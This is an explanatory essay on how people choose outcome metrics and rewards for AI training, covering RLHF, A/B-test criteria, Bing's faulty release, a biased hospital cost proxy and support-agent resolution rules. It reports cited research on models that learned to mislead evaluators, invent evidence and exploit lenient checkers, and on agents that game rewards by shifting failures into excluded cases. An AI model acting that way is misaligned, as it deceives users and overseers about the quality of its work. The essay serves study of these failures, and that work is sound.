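# Human judgment in choosing outcome metrics for AI training

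## What outcome training is and which decisions it leaves to people

Outcome training means training an AI system on the measured results of what it does. For example, a company that uses an AI agent to answer customers' messages can record whether a customer had to write again, how much money the agent refunded and whether the customer was still a customer three months later, then train the agent to improve those figures. An outcome metric is a figure like these, computed from what happened after the system acted. The established alternative is to have people read the agent's answers and say which are better. Some researchers see outcome metrics as a way to avoid the limits of those readers' judgment, since whether a customer stays or leaves does not depend on what a reader thinks of the answer. But people still have to decide what to record and how much each figure matters, and researchers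 disagree about how much the same limits affect those decisions.

### Rewards, policies and raters

Both approaches use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward for each attempt, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. The resulting behaviour is described by a policy, a rule that assigns actions to situations. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, define a policy as a mapping from the current time and state to a probability distribution over actions, and the best policy as the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. For the support agent, the situation is a customer's message plus the account history, and the action is a reply or a refund. Nobody writes the policy down; training shapes it over many conversations, and the company conveys what it wants through the reward.

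The rules of a board game determine who has won, which provides a reward for training, but conversations have no such rules, so developers of language models turned to human judgments. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works. Developers first collect judgments from raters, often on which of two answers is better. They then train a separate network, called a reward model, to imitate those judgments. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An extra term in the calculation can keep the language model from changing too much during this last step. Raters judge only a sample of the answers, and the reward model scores the rest.

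Human ratings are attractive because people find it easier to recognise good behaviour than to demonstrate it or write a formula for it. A formula usually rewards a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, and a strong learner finds cases where the two differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall the textbook case of a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust so that it can collect more, and a boat in a racing game that loops in place to gather points and never wins the race. Researchers call raising the reward in a way its designers did not want "reward hacking". Casper and colleagues list some protection against it, compared with hand-written proxies, among the advantages of RLHF. This history is awkward for outcome training, because human raters were introduced partly to remedy the problems of measured rewards.

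### What raters get wrong

Many of the rater mistakes that Casper and colleagues list have ordinary causes, such as fatigue or, for people paid by the item, an incentive to hurry. Raters would make other mistakes however careful they were. In one experiment, raters judged a robotic hand from two-dimensional images, and the policy learned to move the hand between them and the object, which made it look as if the hand was reaching for the object. In another, people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

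Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of training against such raters. In their question-answering task, a model read a long passage, picked one of two candidate answers, and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, who could see the passage, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After RLHF, they agreed with the model 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model, but the model's accuracy barely improved. With the reward model built for this task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to quote selectively, invent evidence, and make consistent but false arguments.

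Three minutes is short and the model was small (seven billion parameters), so the figures may not apply to patient experts or current systems. But the mechanism is general. Training rewarded approval, so it increased whatever won approval, including skill at defending wrong answers.

### The case for measured outcomes

Those evaluators said yes too often. The argument for doing without raters relies more on the opposite mistake, rejecting something good. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, and David Silver, his former doctoral student and then head of reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, made the best-known version of this argument in 2025, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*.

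In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent may find a strategy better than any the rater knows. If the strategy looks wrong to the rater, it gets a low score, and training makes it rarer. The rater's understanding then becomes an "impenetrable ceiling" on the agent's performance.

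Their remedy is a grounded reward, a signal that comes from the environment after the agent has acted. They list about two dozen examples, including profit, sales, exam results, error rates, energy consumption and likes. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and a language tutor from exam results. People can also supply the signal if they judge after experiencing the consequences, as when someone eats a cake and reports that it was tasty. An expert's approval of the recipe doesn't count, because it comes before anyone has eaten the cake. By this definition, a customer who confirms the next day that the router works provides a grounded reward.

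Outcome training has an excellent record in closed domains. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics, started from about a hundred thousand proofs, generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker, and later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human raters would have hindered this training if they had judged play by its elegance or proofs by their style.

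The same could happen in customer support. Imagine that customers with a failing connection cancel less often when the agent immediately tells them the repair will take four days than when it starts with an apology and a list of things to try. A rater following a style guide may well mark the blunt reply down, but it would score better on cancellations even if nobody at the company could explain why.

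Wei makes the point more generally in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which observes that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. From this Wei derives a "law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. People can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases in advance. Practitioners put great weight on verifiability. Every project in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to such training, uses a reward that a program could check, without a second neural network to approximate the judgment.

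The argument is correct on its central point, that a result can be measured without knowing how anyone reached it. A rater has to follow an answer to judge it, so ratings become less reliable as answers get harder. But counting the customers who wrote again is equally easy whether the agent is brilliant or dull.

Wei attaches five conditions, however. The first is that "everyone agrees what good solutions are". The others are that solutions can be checked quickly, that many can be checked at once, that the result tracks quality closely, and that it ranks solutions by degree. Chess easily meets the first condition. Customer support does not, because a customer who wants a refund and the department that pays for it have different ideas of a good solution. Checking is also slow in support, since a cancellation may come months after the conversation that caused it. Even physics problems with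 fixed answers can be hard to grade. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists audited cases from leading benchmarks and sorted them into errors by the model, errors by the grader and errors in the benchmark itself. Some questions needed an extra boundary condition before they had a determinate answer.

### Where the judgment goes

According to the opposing thesis, which starts from that first condition, outcome training still relies on human judgment but moves it from rating many single answers to making a few decisions about what to measure. The metric designer is whoever makes those decisions, and in practice may be an engineer, a product manager or a committee.

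*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) examines this work through six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. It opens with the example of an employer who wants to hire "good" employees, perhaps personable ones for the sales floor. Personable is hard to measure, so the employer settles for the applicants with the highest predicted sales. Later tests of how well the model predicts sales will not reveal that the question has changed. Passi and Barocas found that teams negotiate such translations as they go and seldom think about the ethics of them, while outsiders who assess the finished model mostly take the translation for granted. They studied prediction, where no agent acts on its own, but a metric designer takes the same step from an aim to a number.

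The other half of the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how much can depend on that step. For programming tasks, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. A pilot study had shown that their evaluators typically tried a program on two or three simple tests, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. During training, a computer ran each program and recorded the result without any human rating, which makes the reward an outcome metric in the full sense. Human approval rose by 14.3 points, but correctness barely changed. Correctness was also measured with tests, an average of 34 per problem, which people had written without time pressure. The reward and the correctness measure both came from running code, but the choice of tests made the first a bad target and the second a good one. Wen and colleagues made the bad choice deliberately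 to imitate hurried evaluators, but a hurried designer could make it by mistake.

The thesis has a weak and a strong version, which need separate evidence. The weak version is only that people make these decisions, which hardly anyone denies. Silver and Sutton themselves propose that the user's goal determine which signals the reward combines, and that users adjust the reward as they go. In *The Second Half*, the AI researcher Shunyu Yao, an enthusiast for reinforcement learning, expects and welcomes a shift in the field from solving problems to defining them, and thinks the skills it needs will be closer to a product manager's.

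In the strong version, metric designers are limited by the same capability gap that makes raters fail, between what a person can understand or foresee and what the system can do. A designer who cannot foresee how a capable agent will raise a number will define that number badly and then mistake its rise for success.

The strong version does not follow from the weak one. Someone who plays Go badly can still state the rule for winning, and that rule is enough to train a player stronger than any human. In Go, then, people can say what result they want without foreseeing the ways of getting it. Defenders of the strong version have to show that people can't do this in customer support, hiring or medicine.

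Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue mainly that designers leave things out. In their example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot does well in tests on grass and dirt. When it later encounters lava, it may drive straight in, because the engineer never thought of lava and the reward has no sensible value for it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which cannot contain a term for every state of the world, and says that designers make errors in reward functions "unintentionally and unavoidably". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models, where a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

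Incompleteness shows that designers miss cases, but that probably isn't enough by itself. Contracts are incomplete too, and commerce goes on because courts and customs fill the gaps. The strong version of the claim also requires that the missed cases matter more as systems improve. This can happen through over-optimisation. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how pushing on a proxy first improves the real aim and then harms it. This differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model does better on the proxy even on new examples, and the problem is the proxy itself. For example, a stronger support agent, given more training, is more likely than a weak one to learn that confusing customers keeps them from writing again.

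However, a metric designer works under far better conditions than a rater. A designer can take weeks, consult colleagues, run trials and revise, while the evaluators in the question-answering experiment had three minutes for each answer. The designer also has to say what the company wants, which the company has some authority to decide, whereas the rater has to say whether a difficult answer is right. But a designer's mistake affects every conversation in training, and a rater's affects only one comparison.

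### The decisions in one formula

A simple formula shows where these slips can occur. For a policy π, the designer asks training to

maximise R(π) = w₁m₁(π) + w₂m₂(π) + … + wₙmₙ(π)

subject to gⱼ(π) ≤ bⱼ + δⱼ for every guardrail j.

Each m is a measured quantity and each w is its weight, negative for costs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same weighted sum for their robot, with features of its route as the quantities. Each g is a guardrail metric, a quantity that is not the target but must not get worse by more than a set amount. Here every g measures a harm, so lower is better; b is its present level and δ the margin by which it may rise. Training finds π and measurement supplies b. The rest comes from a person. For the support agent it might look like this:

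| What a person supplies | An example for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Quantities (m) | Settled conversations; dollars refunded |
| Event and time window for each | Settled: the customer does not write again about the same problem within 7 days. Refunded: the money leaves the company within 30 days |
| Weights (w) | 50 for each settled conversation; −1 for each dollar refunded |
| Guardrails (g) | Share of customers who complain formally within 30 days; share who cancel within 90 days |
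| Margins (δ) | Complaints: 0.2 percentage points; cancellations: 0.5 percentage points |

The weights can decide which agent the company gets. Suppose that over 1,000 conversations policy A settles 700 and refunds $4,000, while policy B settles 760 and refunds $9,000. With a weight of 50 on each settlement, A scores 31,000 and B scores 29,000. With a weight of 100, A scores 66,000 and B scores 67,000. The order flips at a weight of about 83, where B's 60 extra settlements offset its extra $5,000 in refunds. Data can help set the weight, for instance by showing how much more customers spend after a settled conversation, but only after somebody has decided to value settled conversations by that spending.

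The event and its window involve further decisions. An agent that promises a refund "within ten working days" gets credit for a settled conversation after seven days, whether or not the refund ever arrives. A 30-day window would catch the broken promise but delay the training signal by more than three weeks. Neither window distinguishes a customer who gave up from one who got help. Someone, or some model, must also decide whether a second message is about "the same problem" or a new one.

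*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts an agent that operates a computer as successful if "a reasonable user" would consider the task done. This definition requires assumptions about what such a user cares about, for example that somebody who wants a restaurant table will accept any booking site unless they said otherwise. No adequate program exists for judging many other things, such as whether a refusal was appropriate or a long answer was coherent. Developers often use a language model to evaluate these, and *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that changes as small as reordering the options can shift results by as much as the gains that researchers report.

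The direction of a checker's errors also matters. In the small experiments of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models exploited checkers that were too generous, whereas checkers that were too strict only diluted the training. The paper advises designers who must err to err towards strictness, which for the support company would favour the longer window. This is a hint more than a rule, because the damage measurements came from a single four-billion-parameter model on one family of tasks.

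The training algorithm optimizes a single number, so guardrails can be added to that number as penalties. *RLVP* (2026) added a penalty for destructive actions to an agent's outcome reward. Compared with training on the outcome alone, destructive actions fell by a factor of six, and the agent issued more productive commands, so it had not simply become passive. The method comes with four checks for the designer: the penalty must attach to a concrete action that a program can verify, the outcome must remain the main source of reward, the safe alternative must earn credit, and the agent must be able to find that alternative early in training without an easy way to fake it. A designer can apply these checks only to harmful actions that someone has already thought of. The support agent's designer thought of complaints and cancellations and added guardrails for both, but neither count includes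 a customer whom the agent misinforms and who never finds out.

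## Deciding which quantity to optimise

The support company has to choose what to measure before it can argue about weights or margins. Most businesses choose from revenue, retention, engagement, completion and reported satisfaction. A company can count any of these accurately, but each leaves out something different. Choosing any of them also involves an assumption about what is good for the user, which designers seldom write down.

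### Five common candidates

Revenue is money from customers, or from advertisers who want to reach them. It has a single unit, and it records what people chose to pay for, which is stronger evidence than their opinions. Treating revenue as a sign that users benefit assumes that people are better off with what they buy. That assumption is reasonable when a customer understands the purchase and could have refused it. It is less reasonable when the support agent talks a confused customer into an upgrade. It barely applies to a search engine, whose users pay nothing because its revenue comes from advertisers.

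Retention measures how many customers remain after some period. Someone who renews a contract has used the service for months, so the decision draws on more experience than a rating of one answer. Using retention as a metric assumes that people return to what serves them, but some stay out of habit or because leaving is a nuisance. Retention is also hard to learn from. In recommendation systems, return visits are sparse and come late, and any one recommendation deserves only part of the credit (*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, 2026). Correlations in past records can mislead too. Microsoft Office 365 customers who see more error messages and crashes cancel less often, as Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) report in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*. This is because heavy users run into more faults and are also less likely to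 leave. A system that learned about retention from those records alone could wrongly infer that crashes reduce cancellations.

Engagement metrics such as clicks, viewing time and likes are convenient for training because they are plentiful and arrive quickly. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes them as still the standard target for recommendation systems, although research has found that optimising them can leave users significantly worse off. Optimising engagement assumes that behaviour shows what people want. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), these signals disproportionately capture fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms learn what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection. For example, someone may watch videos until two in the morning and regret it the next day. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with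 Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models such users facing an algorithm that maximises engagement, and extends the analysis to language models that optimise human approval. In customer support, it isn't even clear whether more engagement is better, since a long conversation may mean that the agent was thorough or that it was useless.

Completion counts the tasks that users finish. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. Completion treats the user's good as whatever the user set out to do. That respects people's own aims better than a click count does, but it doesn't capture whether the task was worth doing or what harm it did to others. Someone also has to work out what the user came for. OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly,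 which can conflict with completion, since someone whose tax question got a complete answer may have no reason to come back until next year.

Reported satisfaction relies on the user's own rating, such as a score from one to five after the conversation. It assumes that users can tell how well the service treated them. But users, like raters, can be fooled by a confident wrong answer and give it five stars. Asking a week later helps because users have tried the advice by then, though fewer will probably reply.

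A single conversation can score well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose the agent falsely tells a customer that a refund is coming. The company keeps the money, the customer rates the conversation highly, and the case closes as complete. Retention is the only one of the five likely to reflect the lie, and that may take months.

### The overall evaluation criterion

Companies that experiment on their websites had to choose which quantity to optimise long before anyone trained language models on outcomes. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, reports that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least ten thousand such tests a year.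 A new version often improves one metric and worsens another, so the company needs a rule for deciding which version is better.

That rule is the overall evaluation criterion, or OEC. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) defines it as a quantitative measure of the experiment's objective. It may be a single metric or a weighted combination of several, like the reward in the support company's formula. Although experimenters use an OEC to choose between existing versions, whereas a reward shapes the behaviour itself, whoever writes either one has to specify what counts as better.

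Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, set out what a usable criterion needs. The company must be able to measure it within the experiment, which often lasts two weeks or less. It must be sensitive enough to change detectably when the product gets better or worse. And the company must have reason to believe that raising it improves some long-term objective.

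These requirements conflict. A count of clicks is sensitive and available the same day, but its connection to long-term value is doubtful. Repeat visits are more likely to predict that value but are much harder to measure well. Kohavi and Longbotham give the example of a two-week experiment with 100,000 users, which may be able to detect a 1% change in one metric but only a 3% change in another. If visits are the second metric, a release that reduces them by 2% will often go unnoticed. Running the test longer doesn't necessarily help, because extra weeks don't add statistical power for visits per user. An agent that learns from such a metric has the same problem, since it needs a great many conversations to distinguish the effect of any one habit from noise.

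The requirement about long-term value also depends on a belief. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of the textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, requires only that people believe the criterion drives long-term objectives. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018) similarly defines the criterion as a measure of user behaviour "assumed to correlate with the quality of the service". Statistical tests can check part of this belief against past experiments, but someone must first specify the long-term objective.

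The same literature contains some of the best evidence for trusting measured outcomes over expert forecasts. Only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metrics they were meant to improve. In 2012 an employee at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested lengthening the headlines of advertisements by moving text up from the line below. Colleagues gave the idea low priority, and it waited more than six months until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. It raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Bing staff had judged the idea before seeing its results, which is what Silver and Sutton object to in raters, and an experiment corrected them. But Bing also weighed revenue against measures of users' experience, which had not significantly worsened. A rise in revenue alone would not have been enough to judge the change a success,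 as another Bing experiment shows.

### The faulty release at Bing

The main long-term goals of Bing's executives were a larger query share (Bing's portion of all searches) and more revenue per search. During one experiment, a bug caused Bing to show some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

Kohavi and colleagues explain that queries rose because people who didn't find what they wanted searched again. People also clicked on more advertisements, because the ordinary results had become so bad that the advertisements looked relevant by comparison. They compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money until the customers go elsewhere. If Bing had treated both rises as improvements, it would have deliberately made its search results worse.

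To find a better criterion, the team split the number of distinct queries in a month into three factors:

distinct queries = users × (sessions per user) × (distinct queries per session)

A session begins with a query and ends after thirty minutes of inactivity. The number of users is no use as a metric in an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many users each group contains. Queries per session should fall if the search engine improves, since people who find the answer at once don't need to rephrase the question. But it also falls when people give up, so the Bing team wanted to reduce it only if users completed their tasks. Sessions per user should rise if the search engine improves, because satisfied people come back, and Bing made it a key component of its criterion.

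In an invented example of how the total can mislead, an average user has 10 sessions a month with 2.0 queries in each, or 20 queries. After a bad release, the user has 9.5 sessions with 2.4 queries in each, or 22.8 queries. Queries have risen by 14% and sessions have fallen by 5%. Both figures are correct and come from the same logs. A bigger sample would make them more precise but wouldn't show whether the release was a success. To decide that, the team needed a premise from outside the data, namely that a search engine exists to help people find an answer or finish a task quickly. A puzzle website might reasonably treat the extra activity per session as good news.

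The team sensibly inferred that badly served users would eventually leave, but the bug didn't prove it. A later experiment cited by Sigerson and colleagues supports the inference. Bing deliberately made its results less relevant, and users worked harder at rephrasing their queries, gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Sessions per user is still a proxy. Someone who fails to find an answer, gives up and tries again an hour later produces two sessions for one task. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they had no good way to identify tasks, so they counted sessions instead.

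Short-term numbers mislead in this way less often than the Bing story suggests, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Most of the workshop's participants thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse, and suspected that published accounts exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The participants also admitted that systematic public evidence is scarce, and companies usually stop tests with very large effects early, so there is little long-run data on those.

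The exceptions cluster in a few areas, one of which is content quality. For a random group of users, Facebook applied fewer of the rules that penalise low-quality material such as clickbait. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. A system rewarded for watch time at three weeks would have learned to promote those videos.

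Another reason not to apply the 95% figure to AI training is that it describes changes employees thought might improve the product. A trained agent's changes come from a search for whatever raises the number, which may lead straight to the exceptions. Human teams can do this too. One participant described "metric gaming", in which a company notices that activity after 7 days has predicted activity after 60 days and starts sending notifications every 7 days. The early number rises, but it no longer means what it meant in the older experiments. Harry Shum, who then ran research and development at Bing, wrote in an introduction to Craswell and Radlinski's *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* that the choice of a stand-in for satisfaction strongly influences the results once the learning systems are powerful enough. Shum found this surprising, but it is consistent with what we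 would expect from over-optimisation.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong quantity

Engineers at Bing knew at once that something was wrong because they could see the poor search results. A bad metric is more dangerous when its output looks normal. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case in American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. The programmes pay for dedicated nurses and additional appointments, so places are limited, and hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most.

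The researchers obtained the software's scores for patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with their medical records and insurance claims. The main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The software did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and the hospital read a high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

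The software predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. Testing the software against cost would therefore have revealed few problems. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients were also sicker by laboratory measures such as blood sugar and kidney function.

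The discrepancy arises because Black patients receive less care than White patients with the same needs. They generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, to mistrust, and to unequal treatment by doctors. The software correctly predicted these lower costs, but the hospital took them as a sign of better health. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those the hospital identified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

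To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
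| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models is best at predicting the quantity it was trained on, and all of them predict the others reasonably well, so a team could defend any of them with the usual measures of accuracy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would likewise have approved cost as a measure in the original software, because cost was reliable and well recorded. Yet the choice among the three models nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group that would get help.

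Cost was an understandable choice because the programmes aimed partly to save money and it was the standard target across the industry, including at non-profit hospitals and universities. Doctors did little to correct the resulting racial bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Changing the target helped far more. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers to try an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The index reduced the bias by 84% on the measure they used.

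This case supports the view that designers make consequential mistakes, but it is poor evidence that the cause is a system more capable than they are. The software was ordinary, and researchers had known for at least two decades that less is spent on Black patients than on others with the same need, so the designers could have used that knowledge. An independent team found the fault by measuring something other than cost, and people then largely repaired it. The software also could only predict costs, not change them. An agent rewarded for lowering costs could increase its reward by discouraging patients from seeking care.

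### One set of coding tools, several verdicts

The choice of quantity matters just as much when a company wants to know whether an AI system is any good. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on their use of AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared the two about 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

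The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, a synchronous agent writes and edits code alongside the developer, and an asynchronous agent works on a task alone. The researchers measured output at successive stages, starting with lines of code. Developers save related changes as a "commit", ask colleagues to review changes through a "pull request", and package a project as a release that others can install.

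| What the researchers counted | Effect of autocomplete | Effect of synchronous agents | Level with all tools, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

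A manager who counts lines of code will think the tools have transformed the company, while one who counts releases will see a useful improvement. The gap between the 180% increase in commits and the 30% increase in releases is slightly overstated, because the commit figure includes work by asynchronous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. Without those agents, the increase in commits is about 140%, still several times the increase in releases.

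The effect disappears further along. New applications on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new applications received in their first three months stayed roughly the same between 2024 and 2025, and the share of these applications with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android applications were also flat, and downloads of Chrome extensions continued to fall.

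Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in releases than in code to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a product for launch. Their study is observational, but they compared the results with those for two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, so a burst of enthusiasm around adoption is unlikely to explain the results. They cannot tell whether the new applications go unused because they are poor or because nobody finds them. Their data also do not cover software that companies write for internal use.

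Downloads come last, but they also depend on search rankings, advertising and how many rival applications appeared that month. A coding agent that learned from downloads would get credit and blame for all of these. Lines of code depend directly on what the agent does, but an agent can produce more of them by writing verbose code. The researchers used commits for their main comparison between tools, and they note that the field has no agreed measure of programmer productivity. Commits are a fair measure of how much more code a developer produces, but a company that wants to know whether its customers have better software needs another measure.

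The choice of metric also affects what people try to fix. Based on the study it describes, Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, recommends moving staff and money to the later stages, where projects now wait. A company that tracked only commits would have no reason to do this.

### Profit, by when and for whom

Telling an agent to maximise profit is an incomplete instruction, even leaving aside the choices involved in computing profit. A business owner may still find the alternatives too complicated and prefer to train the agent on profit, since that is what the company wants, and let it work out the rest. The owner has every right to want profit, and it subtracts refunds from sales in the same unit, so nobody has to invent a weight for each.

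A company that optimises for profit must first choose the period over which to measure it. In the earlier example, policy B refunded $5,000 more than policy A over 1,000 conversations. Suppose B also keeps ten customers who would otherwise have left, each bringing in $60 of profit a month. B is $4,400 behind after one month, draws level during the ninth, and is $2,200 ahead after a year. A company that is short of cash may be right to measure profit over one month.

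*Introduction and Motivation* rejects profit as a criterion for experiments because a company can raise it for a while simply by raising prices. The chapter instead recommends customer lifetime value, the worth of a customer over the whole relationship. This better reflects what most owners want, but a two-week test cannot observe it, so the company must still choose something measurable that might predict it. Longer tests can also stop too soon. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe accepted that estimates of long-run effects involve human judgment. Managers often know how a new product change differs from past ones, and the participants thought it proper to adjust the forecast accordingly.

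The instruction also doesn't specify whose gain should count. In the hospital case, cost was a sensible target for whoever paid the bills but a bad one for a sick patient who had trouble getting to a doctor. Companies often reply that their interests coincide with their customers'. OpenAI tells its users, "Our goals are aligned with yours", on the grounds that people who get real help will want more of it. This is often true over a long enough period, because badly treated customers leave if they notice the bad treatment and have somewhere else to go. But if a support agent misstates the refund rules and a customer loses $40 without ever learning the correct ones, the company keeps the extra $40 in profit however long the period.

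Finally, few owners want profit by every available means, so they need to state the exceptions. When Bing added extra links to its advertisements, revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and measures of user engagement got worse. The experiment's criterion was higher revenue per user without harm to engagement, so this version failed. Bing then showed fewer advertisements per search to make room for the links. Kohavi and Longbotham report that this second version still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year, with no net effect on users. An agent rewarded only for revenue would have had no incentive to look for it.

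## Defining what counts as success and what errors cost

To turn a goal such as completion or profit into a reward, a company has to specify which event counts, how long to wait for it, which cases to leave out and how heavily to penalise each kind of error. These seemingly minor choices can reverse the ranking of two policies.

### A thousand conversations, counted three ways

In a hypothetical test, two new policies for the support agent each handle 1,000 conversations. Under policy A, 450 customers confirm that the agent solved their problem, 400 ask for a person, and 150 leave silently. Of those 150, 30 write again about the same problem within seven days. Under policy B, 350 confirm, 250 ask for a person, and 400 leave silently, of whom 200 write again within seven days.

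| What counts as a completed conversation | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| The customer confirms a solution | 45% | 35% |
| The customer confirms or leaves silently | 60% | 75% |
| The same, minus customers who return within 7 days | 57% | 55% |

Policy A wins by the first rule, B by the second, and A narrowly by the third, even though the logs are identical. The rules differ in how they count customers who leave silently. The first rule counts only confirmations as successes, so every silent customer is a failure, although plenty of satisfied people just close the window. The second counts all silent customers as successes, including the 200 who came back to B. The third uses better evidence, but it still counts A's other 120 silent customers and B's other 200 as successes without confirmation that they got help.

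A company could try to avoid the all-or-nothing choice by giving partial credit for silence. If a confirmation is worth 1 and a silent exit is worth x, A scores 450 + 150x and B scores 350 + 400x. The scores are equal at x = 0.4, so a manager who guesses that half of silent customers were satisfied will pick B, while one who guesses a third will pick A. Using the same x for both policies is also questionable, because 80% of A's silent customers stayed away and only 50% of B's did.

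The length of the window matters for the same reason. When all silence counts as success, B is ahead by 150 conversations. Over seven days, returns remove 170 more conversations from B's total than from A's. If a shorter window catches the same fraction of returns under both policies, B stays ahead whenever that fraction is below about 88% (150 ÷ 170). A company that checks after three days could therefore easily deploy B, even though it would have deployed A had it waited the full week.

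Exclusions can have a larger effect than either of these. Suppose the company leaves out every conversation that goes to a person, because it seems unfair to blame the agent for requests it isn't allowed to handle. With returns subtracted, A succeeds in 570 of 600 conversations (95%) and B in 550 of 750 (73%). But an agent that passed 950 customers to staff and settled 50 trivial requests would score 100%. Training can raise a score by moving failures into the excluded group, as happened with Composer, Cursor's coding model.

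### What sellers count as resolved

Companies that charge for each conversation their support agent resolves have to decide what counts as resolved, and several have published their definitions. According to Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom charges $0.99 when its agent, Fin, gives an answer and the customer either confirms that it helped or leaves without asking for more. Intercom's *Fin pricing* adds that 24 hours of silence after the last answer is enough. Its competitors Zendesk, HubSpot and Ada use different rules, set out respectively in *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), *Understand the customer agent* and *Resolution rate optimization*.

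| Seller | What must happen | How long silence must last | What prevents or cancels the resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Fin gives an answer, and the customer confirms it or leaves | 24 hours | The customer asks for more help, then or later in the same conversation |
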